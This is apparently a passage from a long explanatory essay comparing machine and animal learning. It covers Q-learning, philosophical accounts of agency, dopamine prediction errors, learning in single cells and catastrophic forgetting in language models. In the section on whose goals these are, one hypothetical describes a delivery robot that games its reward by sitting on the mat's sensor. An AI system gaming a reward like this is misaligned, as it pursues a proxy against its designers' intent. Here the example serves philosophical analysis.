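R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. In this example, γ, the discount on later rewards, is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the program corrects half of the error each time.

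When the program first tries B, it gets no reward, and its estimate for the second room is 0. The error is 0, so its estimate for B does not change. It then takes C, receives 10 and raises its estimate for C to 5. The next time it tries B, the reward is still 0, but the estimate for the second room is now 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for B rises to 2.25, already more than A can ever be worth. With further play, the estimate for C approaches 10 and the estimate for B approaches 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while A stays near 1, so the program settles on B. It has to try B more than once before this happens, which is one reason such systems often begin by acting at random.

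In Butlin's terms, the program has learned the instrumental value of B, its value as a way of getting something else. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two requirements. First, some of its outputs must be selective responses to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

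Suppose the game is changed so that the program chooses repeatedly among several slot machines with different average payouts. It can learn which one pays best, but nothing it does changes the choice it faces next. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. A program that receives a complete map of the game and calculates the best route isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. But if someone stops the training once the program reliably chooses B, it is still an agent, because its choices still come from the right kind of history. On this view, a system can be an agent even if it learns nothing during use.

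The most disputable case is an imitator, a second program that learns to copy the trained program's recorded choices through supervised learning. The copy would choose B too, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The 10 in the second room explains the copy's choice only because it explains where the training examples came from. In principle the two programs could end up with identical parameters, yet on Butlin's view only the first would be an agent.

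That is a strange result if agency is supposed to help us predict what a system will do, since identical frozen programs will do identical things. The difference would become visible only if training resumed. If the second room stopped giving rewards, the reinforcement learner would eventually switch to A, while the copy would keep choosing B until someone supplied new examples. Butlin looks to history anyway because AlexNet and DQN both respond to an input without much reasoning on the spot, so they would be hard to tell apart based only on what happens in the moment.

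### Language models trained in both ways

Butlin applied his test to language models in 2022 and concluded that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent. During training, its predictions don't affect the text it sees next. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model never learned to take advantage of this.

Developers now rarely stop at next-word prediction. Dupoux and colleagues describe the usual training of a language model as a huge phase of next-word prediction followed by a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second phase, the model writes answers, people or a program trained on people's judgements score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Butlin mentions an early model of this kind, InstructGPT, but does not say whether it is an agent.

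By Butlin's test, whether the model is an agent depends on what counts as one output. If a whole answer is one output, the model gets a single score and then an unrelated question, much like choosing among slot machines. If each word is an output, the situation is more like the game with two rooms, because early words change what the model has to work with later, the reward comes at the end, and training makes early words that led to good answers more likely. Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, although this simple method only averages the total reward that followed each choice and doesn't record which situations the choice led to. That makes the word-by-word reading reasonable, though it is not the only one.

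The ambiguity matters less when developers train a model on tasks with many steps. A model might run code, read the error message and try a correction, and receive a reward only if the program works. The environment now responds between the model's outputs, and the model can learn to run a test because the result will be useful later. If Butlin's account is right, a model trained this way is an agent, at least in such tasks. His 2022 conclusion doesn't count against this, because it was about models trained by prediction alone.

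Prediction still accounts for much of what such a model does. Butlin holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as reinforcement learning comes to explain more of their outputs. So on his view, some of a language model's outputs could be actions and others not. People also do many things, such as blinking, that aren't actions.

### Reasons, degrees and coherence

On the account so far, an agent needs only to have learned what its outputs lead to. The program in the game stores no information about why B is good. It has a number for each option and picks the option with the highest. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin went further and argued that some systems act for reasons. These systems learn a model of their environment and use it to search ahead. In the game, such a system would store the facts that B leads to the second room and that C yields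 10 there, and would work out from them that it should choose B. As Butlin sees it, the system represents facts that count in favour of its action, given its goal, and acts because of them.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that searching ahead isn't sufficient for acting on a reason. The human brain constantly calculates the likely results of small muscle movements, and we can neither reflect on those calculations nor become aware of them. If searching ahead were sufficient, they might count as our reasons. Dung proposes that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs it could combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and if it could also consider its reasons as reasons and accept or reject them. He leaves open whether this combination is necessary. He thinks that some present or near-future systems may have the flexible beliefs. The ability to reflect is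 a much higher standard, and Dung suggests that perhaps only humans and some intelligent animals act for reasons at all.

Dung would rather not sort systems into agents and everything else. He rates them on five scales, and a system can score high on one and low on another:

| Scale | What raises the score | Dung's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them despite disturbance | All living things; a chess program |
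| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Animals; game-playing reinforcement learners |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help | Animals; robots that pursue goals |
| Planning | Having learned what is useful for later; planning far ahead | Scrub jays; reinforcement learners |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

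This explains how people can disagree about whether the same system is an agent. Dung notes that ChatGPT starts to act only when someone prompts it, so it scores low on autonomy, whatever it may be able to do afterwards. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only the eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on everything else.

Dung follows Dennett in counting a system as minimally goal-directed, the lowest step on the scale of goals, if describing it in terms of goals helps people predict or understand what it does. By that standard, even a language model trained only on prediction has the goal of predicting text accurately, though on Butlin's account it does not. Dung's standard is convenient for comparing systems, but it is very easy to meet. A chess program meets it because it can be described as trying to capture a queen, and it would be odd to conclude from this alone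 that the program wants anything.

Dung's scales also depend on a system's history more than they appear to. He requires an account of agency to be neutral about origins, so that both evolution and design could produce an agent, but his scales still take into account whether the system has learned. He agrees with Butlin that planning contributes to agency only if the system has learned what leads to what. A high score for autonomy also requires that the system can develop goals its designer did not deliberately give it, as a cat acquires new preferences over its life.

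In *Representation and Agency*, Shea adds a separate dimension of agency that the other accounts mostly leave out: mechanisms that keep a system's goals in a fairly stable balance. Without them, he observes, a system could represent its goals and calculate perfectly well how to reach them, yet undo with one action what it achieved with another. An assistant program might delete old files to save space and then download them again to complete an archive. Each step would make sense, but the program would achieve neither goal. Shea's own example of such balancing is a person at a buffet who eats less than he would like because his friends would think less of him. People are often inconsistent too, so the requirement can only be a matter of degree. Shea expects the need for such mechanisms to grow as the ways of choosing actions become more complex.

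Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this kind of unity. Training can reward a model for one thing in one set of tasks and for something else in another, and nothing in how the rewards are calculated requires the model to weigh the two consistently. As Shea says, engineers would have to build in that consistency or train for it. It would also make the system easier to rely on, because people could better predict which goal it would pursue when its goals conflict.

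### If training is more like evolution

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent with the evolution of the human species, and in-context learning with what a person learns in a lifetime. Buckman, who writes about machine learning, thinks people have chosen the wrong comparison by assuming, as everyone else in this discussion has, that gradient descent is the machine's learning.

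Buckman starts with differences that people often cite against machine learning. A language model trains on vastly more text than any person reads. Teaching it a new skill by gradient descent takes a large set of examples, while a person may need only an explanation. Training on one skill can also ruin another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, whereas human skills tend to fade slowly. If gradient descent corresponds to evolution, these differences are unsurprising. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of lives, and it too can lose old abilities. Once trained, a model can pick up a task from a few examples, as a person can. He adds that the two processes are mathematically connected, since under certain assumptions the expected change in an inherited trait follows the slope of fitness, much as a parameter follows the slope of the error score.

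If he is right, Dretske and Butlin have been examining the wrong part of a machine's history. Dretske excluded what evolution had built into an organism, so he would have to exclude what gradient descent had built into a model. A newly trained model would resemble a newborn animal with elaborate instincts. It could become an agent only during a conversation or a task, for instance by trying something, reading that it had failed and changing its approach. That could satisfy Butlin's requirements in some cases, but the agent might last only as long as the model's input, because the model loses what it picked up from the input once the input is gone.

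Buckman himself gives two reasons why the comparison is imperfect. Language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a baby. One of his readers replied that the number of parameters exaggerates a model's effective size, which may be true. The second reason is the greater difficulty, because a model's training text consists largely of what people learned during their lives and wrote down. A language model starts its first conversation knowing French and the rules of chess, which no child is born knowing. So training seems to play the role of schooling as well as evolution.

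Butlin's own comparison supports the opposite view. He says that natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population, whereas learning changes a single system in response to feedback on its own behavior. Gradient descent normally adjusts one set of parameters, without reproduction or competition, and in that respect it is learning. Buckman's analogy helps in comparing how many examples a child and a machine need, but it can't settle which part of a machine's history makes it an agent, because training resembles evolution in some ways and learning in others.

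### Learning without the engineers

Dupoux and colleagues accept the usual comparison between training and a person's learning, and think that machines compare poorly because people do so much of the work. They propose assigning the jobs that engineers now do to parts of the machine.

System A learns by observing. The paper's example from childhood is face recognition. At six months, babies can tell apart both individual people and individual monkeys, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces and can no longer tell monkeys apart. A language model learns this way when it is trained to predict the next word. System A handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot decide which data to get next and has trouble separating causes from coincidences.

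System B learns by acting. Toddlers learn to walk by rolling, crawling, standing and wobbling until something works, not by studying adults. Reinforcement learning is the machine equivalent. It is good at finding new solutions but needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward.

System A and System B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict what an action will lead to, so System B doesn't have to try everything. System B can turn the head or pick up the toy, which gives System A something useful to observe. In present language models the two hardly interact, because engineers do all the training on prediction first and the reinforcement learning afterwards.

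System M, for meta-control, would determine which of the other parts learns, from what and when. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty, prediction errors or low energy, and connect or disconnect those parts accordingly, without processing images or movements itself. A machine that kept failing to open a box might stop trying and watch someone else do it, or replay its earlier attempts from memory.

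Somebody would still have to set all this up, and Dupoux and colleagues propose doing it with two nested loops. A set of numbers, φ, acts as a genome and determines System M and the starting state of Systems A and B. In the inner loop, the machine goes through a simulated life in which A and B change with experience while M stays fixed. In the outer loop, a procedure adjusts φ to improve a score for the whole life before the next life begins. This would take a great deal of computation, since each life gives the outer loop only one data point and the method might need millions of lives. They describe their design as a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away.

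The blueprint counts against the claim that machines differ in kind from living learners, because it includes every missing ability as a component. A machine could choose its own data, switch between ways of learning and notice its own failures if somebody managed to build those components, and it would not have to produce its own parts to do so. A different design could therefore close the gap, though more data would not, so the difference comes from how the machines are designed rather than from their not being alive.

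System M can't revise its rules for switching between observing and acting, but Dupoux and colleagues think the same may be true of people. That possibility also weakens the case for seeing such a machine as less free than a child to change how it learns. They concede that the idea sounds extreme, since children go to school to acquire new ways of learning, but argue that a fixed controller could also support learning from instruction and imagination. If so, a child who learns how to study hasn't changed the deepest rules by which she learns.

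People would still decide how a whole life is scored and choose the simulated worlds. Dupoux and colleagues describe these as the only parts still made by hand.

### Whose goals these are

Defenders of the biological view can accept nearly all of this and still object that none of it makes the goals the machine's own. In the game with two rooms, somebody chose both the reward of 10 for C and the discount, γ. If γ had been 0.05, B would have been worth only 0.5 and the program would have settled on A, so a designer also determined how much later rewards counted. Butlin openly sets aside theories of agency that focus on living things, including the one behind Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions, because he is asking a different question. He wants to explain what distinguishes systems that have goals from systems that merely have functions.

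Butlin's explanation even gives the defenders some support. The heart's function is to pump blood, he says, because hearts that pumped helped their owners leave descendants. Learning can create standards in a similar way, since it preserves whatever had the right effects. When it preserves outputs for what they contribute to reward over a whole episode, Butlin says, the system as a whole has a goal. But he adds that ways of learning also have functions, which come from either natural selection or the designers of artefacts. A reinforcement learner's standard of success therefore comes ultimately from the person who built it, much as Jaeger and the other biologists maintain.

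The system still may not serve that person's goals. Suppose that a designer wants a robot to deliver parcels to a doormat and rewards it whenever a sensor under the mat registers a weight. The robot discovers that it can get the reward by sitting on the mat. Training preserves this behavior because it triggers the sensor, so on Butlin's account the robot's goal is to get the reward. Soto and Sonnenschein credit the agency of machines to the people who made them, but this robot is pursuing a goal that its designer never wanted it to have and would like it to abandon. Dupoux and colleagues see a parallel in animals, which evolved under pressure to reproduce but spend much of their time playing and exploring, and sometimes develop addictions. They warn that autonomous machines may go astray in a similar way.

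The accounts based on history can explain how a machine might have a goal that belongs to nobody else, but not why reaching it would matter to the machine. The bird that learns to peck at red pellets gets fed and would go hungry if it learned badly, whereas the robot on the mat gets a higher number and would be no worse off if that number stayed at zero forever. Butlin could fairly reply that agency does not require a benefit to the agent. The defenders would answer that a robot with nothing to lose has a goal only in the sense that we can explain its movements by one.

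## Experiments on learning in animals, children and single cells

The bird that learns to peck at red pellets is a philosopher's deliberately simple example. Experiments on real learners can test some of both sides' assumptions about living things, beginning with the claim that living things choose much of what they learn from.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism passed its movements on to its partner, which couldn't, so the two saw much the same things. They then tested both kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow step on one side and an apparently dangerous drop on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart,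 while those that had been carried showed no sign of it.

Because the images matched, the study is more about causing data than choosing it. Held's experiments with adults support this reading. People who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to compensate if they walked about, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. They also failed to learn when they controlled the wheelchair themselves, although they were then choosing what to look at. Held proposed that walkers can relate each step to the change in view it produces, and that the prisms disturb this relation. In a later experiment, his team let kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they rode. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other.

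Other researchers had trouble repeating the kitten study. One group suspected that the riders had paid less attention. They gave some kittens moving toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. None of these kittens could walk, yet the more attentive ones passed the test. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises another possibility, that the riders saw the drop but had not yet learned how to move their legs in response. The experiment with one eye at a time doesn't rule this out, since a kitten could have learned to connect its leg movements with what it sees through one eye but not the other.

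So moving oneself helps learning, but it probably isn't necessary. Bermejo and colleagues conclude that activity comes in degrees, because starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring it can occur separately. A kitten that steers with its head is passive in one respect and active in another. Machine training methods also vary in how active the learner is. A model that learns from stored text is roughly in the position of the riding kitten, while a reinforcement learner receives the consequences of its own outputs. The carousel experiment's distinction between active and passive learners therefore separates these two training methods about as well as it separates animals from machines.

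### What infants do after a surprise

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, studied what 110 infants aged 11 months learned about and chose to examine. In one scene, a ball or toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, where a wall blocked its path. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw the object resting against the wall, while others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. In a second scene, an object hidden behind one screen turned up behind another.

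Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the object up and down to a sound, such as a squeak, and afterwards moved it alongside a new object while the sound played again. An infant who had connected the sound with the first object should look at that object more. Infants who had seen an apparently impossible event did so, but those who had seen an ordinary one showed no evidence of learning the connection. Surprise did not improve the infants' learning in general, since they showed no measurable learning when the experimenter taught them about a different object after an impossible event.

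Another 40 infants had a minute to play with the object they had watched and a new one. Those who had seen something impossible preferred the object that had done it. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and infants who had seen it float in mid-air tended to drop it. Stahl and Feigenson interpret this behavior as a test of possible explanations. The result is fragile because each group had only ten infants. The overall pattern was statistically strong (p = 0.004), but the tendency to drop the floating object, taken alone, just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

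*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests a simpler explanation of such behaviour: an unexpected change may just make infants try more kinds of action, some of which turn out to be informative. That would explain why surprised infants handle an object more, but it less easily explains why the kind of handling depended on the kind of surprise. A study of pupil size, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, found no sign that 10-month-olds expected a hidden object to be where it should be. If the same is true at 11 months, the second scene may not have violated any expectation about a hidden object, in which case something else has to explain why the infants learned more after it.

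Other experiments support the broader finding that infants select what they learn from. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw, apparently at random, from two boxes of balls in many colours. The infants later spent more time reaching into the box that had produced balls of a single colour. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* reports that 16-month-olds copied new actions better on a toy they had picked themselves. It also reports that infants of seven or eight months looked more at moderately predictable sequences than at very predictable or very unpredictable ones.

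That preference for the middle is useful. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* explains that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random things they can't learn, like the pattern of raindrops. A program rewarded for surprise can get stuck in the same way, and an engineer can give it the same remedy. The infants clearly differ from a model trained on a fixed set of texts, but a machine could also follow a rule such as "examine what you predicted badly, unless you are getting no better at predicting it."

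### Dopamine and the prediction error

The closest match between an animal's brain and a machine-learning method involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles the kind of error that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates. Without the choice of action and the discount on later rewards, that error is

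r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

where r is the reward and V, which takes the place of Q, is the total reward that the learner expects from a situation onwards.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. Before learning, V is 0 throughout, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, V is 1 while the light is on. The light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because it comes unexpectedly and predicts juice, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons behaved in the same way. At first they fired in a burst when the juice came. Later they fired at the signal instead, and when the experimenter withheld the juice, their firing dipped at about the time it was due.

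The match is a little less surprising than it sounds, because computer scientists had developed this method partly from theories of animal conditioning. It is still good evidence that an animal can learn by a procedure that also works in a program. Recent studies complicate this account but don't overturn it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) weakened the link between a signal and a reward for mice, and explain both the animals' behaviour and their dopamine activity by how well the signal predicted the reward (*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*). Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in a preprint that a burst of dopamine helps to produce the animal's response, in addition to its role in learning (*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*).

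In flies, a single kind of dopamine neuron can do several of these things. *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (2026) reports that the same cells carried both moment-to-moment prediction errors and a slower change in activity that developed over many trials as the fly learned. When the experimenters put a gap between the cue and the outcome, both kinds of activity and the learned behaviour appeared later in training. The textbook error is a single number that lasts only one step, so it describes only part of what these cells do.

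### Fast, slow and unreliable learning

The standard method also implies that more trials teach more. If each trial corrects a tenth of the remaining error, one trial corrects 10% of it and ten trials correct about 65%. *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which learning depended on the time between rewards, not the number of repetitions. An animal given ten rewards in a session therefore need not learn more than if it were given one. If the finding holds up, the usual rule is wrong for these animals. It would not show that they learn in a way no program could, because programmers could make a program correct a larger share of the error when more time has passed since the last reward.

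Some learning takes a single experience. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food from then on. *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* describes monkeys that searched for the choice that brought a reward and, once they found it, mostly went straight back to it. The activity pattern of cells at the front of the brain changed on the round right after the search, then stayed much the same. These comparisons covered rounds in which the monkey's first response was correct, so they don't show how often such rapid learning happens.

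The recordings are not enough to contrast the monkeys with machines that need thousands of examples, because a change in activity is not necessarily a change in the connections between neurons. A monkey with long practice at this kind of problem might hold the answer to a new one in its ongoing activity, much as a trained language model picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay fixed. The recordings fit that possibility as well as they fit a sudden change in connections, but the two differ in how long the learning would last.

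Even a simple animal in a controlled laboratory can be inconsistent. Researchers had reported that the worm *C. elegans* becomes less attracted to the odour of butanone after smelling it while starving. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) tried this in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, and the worms' responses ranged between trials from strong avoidance to stronger attraction than before, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Learning by living things also includes infants choosing a toy and monkeys solving a problem in one round, and no single rule obviously governs all of these cases. Anyone who contrasts it with machine learning therefore has to specify which living things and what kind of learning they mean.

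### Whether brains use gradient descent

In a network with several layers, unlike in the model y = wx, any of several connections might be responsible for a wrong output. Backpropagation, the standard solution, works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection, or weight, contributed. Gradient descent then changes every weight accordingly. Researchers have long disputed whether brains do anything similar, partly because nobody has an obvious candidate for the wiring that would carry the errors backwards.

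In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the network's activity changes as a result. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose that brains reverse this order. In their scheme, called prospective configuration, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct output better, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to produce.

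They illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. A minimal version has one middle unit, which the sight of the river activates, and two outputs, for sound and smell. If all three connections have a strength of 1, both expectations start at 1. To match what the bear now senses, the sound output should fall to 0 and the smell output should stay at 1.

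With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the connection to sound to 0.9. It also lowers the connection from the river to the middle unit to 0.9, because that one contributed to the error too. But the smell depends on the same middle unit, so the bear now expects less salmon although it was right about the salmon. In prospective configuration the middle unit first settles at 2/3, a compromise between what the river suggests and what the two outputs require. At that level the smell would come out too weak, so learning strengthens the connection to smell while weakening the other two. A step size of 0.25 gives almost the same correction to the sound and makes the side effects comparable:

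| | Expected sound (should be 0) | Expected smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In simulations, Song and colleagues found that networks of this kind learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation when they had to adjust after every example, as animals do. They also retained more of an old task while learning a new one. The researchers then fitted prospective configuration to existing data from people and animals. In one experiment, people chose between two options, and when one was more likely to be rewarded, the other was less likely. Brain scans suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people lowered their estimate of the chance of reward for that option and raised it for the other. A small network reproduced this pattern when trained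 with prospective configuration, but not with backpropagation.

This is suggestive, but Song and colleagues made no new recordings of neurons, and a larger network might succeed with backpropagation where a small one fails. Their proposal also shares a basic method with machine learning. Once the activity has settled, each weight changes in the direction that lowers a measure of local error, which they describe as gradient descent. If they are right, brains use a form of gradient descent that doesn't rely on backpropagation. Machines can use the scheme too, since Song and colleagues ran their networks on computers. Its main drawback for engineers is the computing time needed for the activity to settle.

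Other researchers are still trying to show how the brain could use backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, published in 2026, describes a model that assigns the errors to dedicated neurons. Standard backpropagation alternates between using the network and training it, and has to store the activity from one phase for the other. The model instead learns continuously. It behaves more like backpropagation or more like a network that is pushed towards a target, depending on how strongly the error signals influence the other neurons. The paper lists measurements that could distinguish the model from its rivals, so experiments are needed to choose between these accounts. They all describe how connections change, and none gives a reason to think that a machine could not change its own connections in the same way.

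### Single cells

To find the lower limit of learning, biologists have studied organisms without neurons. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when jolted but gradually stops responding if harmless jolts continue. This decline in response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation, and few biologists dispute that single cells are capable of it.

A related species, *Stentor roeselii*, can respond in a more elaborate way. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) recounts how Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted an irritating dye at it in 1906. The cell bent away, then used its hairs to drive water at the pipette, then contracted into its holdfast. When it came out after half a minute and met the dye again, it contracted at once, skipping the earlier steps. After several rounds it let go and swam off. Biologists regarded the result as unrepeatable for a century, although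 the only serious attempt to repeat it, in the 1960s, had used the wrong species. In 2019, Jeremy Gunawardena and two colleagues used the right one and confirmed that the cell changes its response.

The claim that single cells can learn associations is much more contentious. Beatrice Gelber claimed in the mid-twentieth century to have trained paramecia to associate a wire with food. Her contemporaries dismissed the work, but Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that the criticisms should be re-examined. A later experiment paired vibration with an electric shock until a paramecium avoided the vibration even without the shock. According to *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, the experiment did not rule out that shocks make the cell more reactive to any stimulus. To rule that out, experimenters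 need a second group that receives the same number of vibrations and shocks, but never together.

The newest claim, about timing, comes from *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Blue light makes these amoebae slow down. The researchers exposed 21 of them to four flashes at regular intervals, then left the light off. When a fifth flash was due, the flow inside the cells slowed by about 30%. There was no comparable slowing when the sixth and seventh were due.

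Mueller and colleagues also report that 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than a fifth at the first missing flash. But 5 of the cells slowed that much in one stretch of undisturbed darkness before the experiment, and 8 did in another, so the comparison across the whole group is better evidence. That comparison still has two weaknesses. The people who measured the flow could not be blinded to which part of the film they were watching, and a chemical rhythm that continued for one cycle after the flashes stopped would produce the same result.

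People remember material better if they spread their study over several sessions, and the same spacing effect occurs in bees, flies and sea slugs. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two lines of human cells that they had altered to make a glowing protein whenever a genetic switch was on. In neurons, that switch helps to form long-term memories. To stand in for study sessions, the researchers gave the cells drugs that set off some of the same chemical reactions as a memory-forming signal in sea slugs.

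Four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger glow a day later than a single twelve-minute pulse, although the total exposure was the same. With one of the drugs, the glow after 24 hours was 29% above that of untreated cells following a single three-minute pulse, and 391% above following four spaced pulses. The protein breaks down quickly, so the later glow meant that the switch was still on. Blocking either of two molecules that neurons use to form memories removed the effect. One of the two lines came from a tumour of immature nerve cells, so the kidney cells are stronger evidence that the effect doesn't need a nervous system.

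### Whether a cell learns as an agent

No one measured any change in how Kukushkin's cells behaved afterwards. They glowed because the experimenters had built the glow in. Kukushkin told Quanta Magazine that requiring a change in behaviour is arbitrary, since the requirement arose because behaviour was easiest to measure in animals. Gershman went further and said that a footprint is a memory. If so, something can hold a memory without learning, as a beach does.

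*Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) also gives a reason not to infer much from these results. It describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, for its opposite, sensitization, and for the spacing effect. If a few interacting genes can produce all three, a cell that shows them need not be acting for a goal. A programmer could write habituation as one line of code that multiplies the strength of a response by 0.8 after every jolt.

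The two philosophical accounts of agency differ on whether these cells are agents. For Jaeger and the other biologists, a *Stentor* is an agent whether or not it learns, because it produces itself and can fail to survive. Butlin's test requires the cell to have learned what its responses lead to. Habituation to jolts doesn't meet this test, because contracting doesn't affect whether another jolt comes. Neither does Pavlovian conditioning, because the shock or food arrives whatever the animal does. Jennings's cell comes closer, because it tries a new response when the last one hasn't worked. But a built-in list of responses, with a rule for moving down it while the irritation lasts, would produce the same sequence without any learning about consequences. The disagreement is about what agency requires, so repeating the experiments more carefully wouldn't resolve it.

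Kidney cells are also a difficult case for the biological account. They produce themselves as thoroughly as a *Stentor* does, but in a body they work for the whole animal and respond to signals from other cells. In the dish, whatever they retain about the timing of a drug is useful only to the experimenters. Self-production may be necessary for having goals of one's own, but we cannot tell from it whose goals the learning serves here.

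The dopamine results leave the same question open in animals that clearly have goals. In the prediction error, r + V(next) − V(present), the reward r can be a monkey's juice or a program's score. Only the juice relieves thirst, but the evidence for that comes from what people know about thirst. A recording of the prediction error would look the same if the juice relieved no thirst.

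## Experiments on whether machines can go on learning

A monkey keeps learning throughout its life, while most deployed language models stop learning when their training ends. Engineers could continue the training but mostly don't, partly because a network that keeps training on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier.

### How a new task damages an old one

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output is ax + bz. Task A has one example, in which x and z are both 1 and the output should be 2. Training starts with both parameters at 0. Because x and z are equal, gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step. Both end up at 1, which gives the correct output of 2.

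Task B also has one example, in which x is 1, z is 0 and the output should be 3. Now someone trains the model on task B alone. As with w in y = wx, each parameter's slope is the miss times its input. The input for b is 0, so b stays at 1, while the input for a is 1, so a rises from 1 to 3 and the model gets task B right. But with b at 1, the model gets task A right only if a is also 1, so on task A's example it now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

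This is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in neural networks in 1989. The model is large enough for both tasks. With a = 3 and b = −1 it would get both right, and it would reach those values if training alternated between the two examples. Training on task B alone doesn't lead to those values, because the error score for task B doesn't include errors on task A. Mixing old examples in with the new ones is called replay. It works well, but it requires keeping the old examples, and most people who adapt a language model don't have its original training text.

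A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. The networks did worse on later tasks, until a deep network was no better than a very simple one. The researchers called this loss of plasticity, and prevented it by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. Because more training of the same kind made the problem worse, the standard networks did differ in kind, by the definition used here, from a learner that keeps its plasticity. But the difference came from how people trained them.

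### Writing facts into a language model

The simplest thing a language model could learn after training is a single fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. Each round of training started from the parameters left by the previous round. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that had not been in its training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

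When training repeated the same statement of each fact, the model ended up answering only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When training used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences, the model answered 46% correctly. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

How well the model retained an early fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In a separate experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised the model's accuracy on the first by about 38 percentage points, whereas using them for the first fact made no clear difference. The toy model behaves similarly, since training on task B caused the damage. O'Neill and colleagues note that they can't exclude a simpler explanation. Repeating one sentence moves the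 parameters further than the same number of steps spread over varied examples, so variety may have helped partly by changing the model less.

The model kept some trace of the facts it had forgotten. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. Typically, 69% of the increase in probability from learning the fact remained. Roughly 70% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the model often seems to have confused one fact with another. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability of only one sentence per fact, so they don't claim that anyone could recover the lost facts.

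After the model learned the twenty facts, even from varied examples, its score on an unrelated test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions also fell, from 81% to 62%. A child might learn twenty facts in an afternoon without getting worse at arithmetic, though the comparison is a little unfair because the model was small by current standards and most of the facts contradicted what it had learned before.

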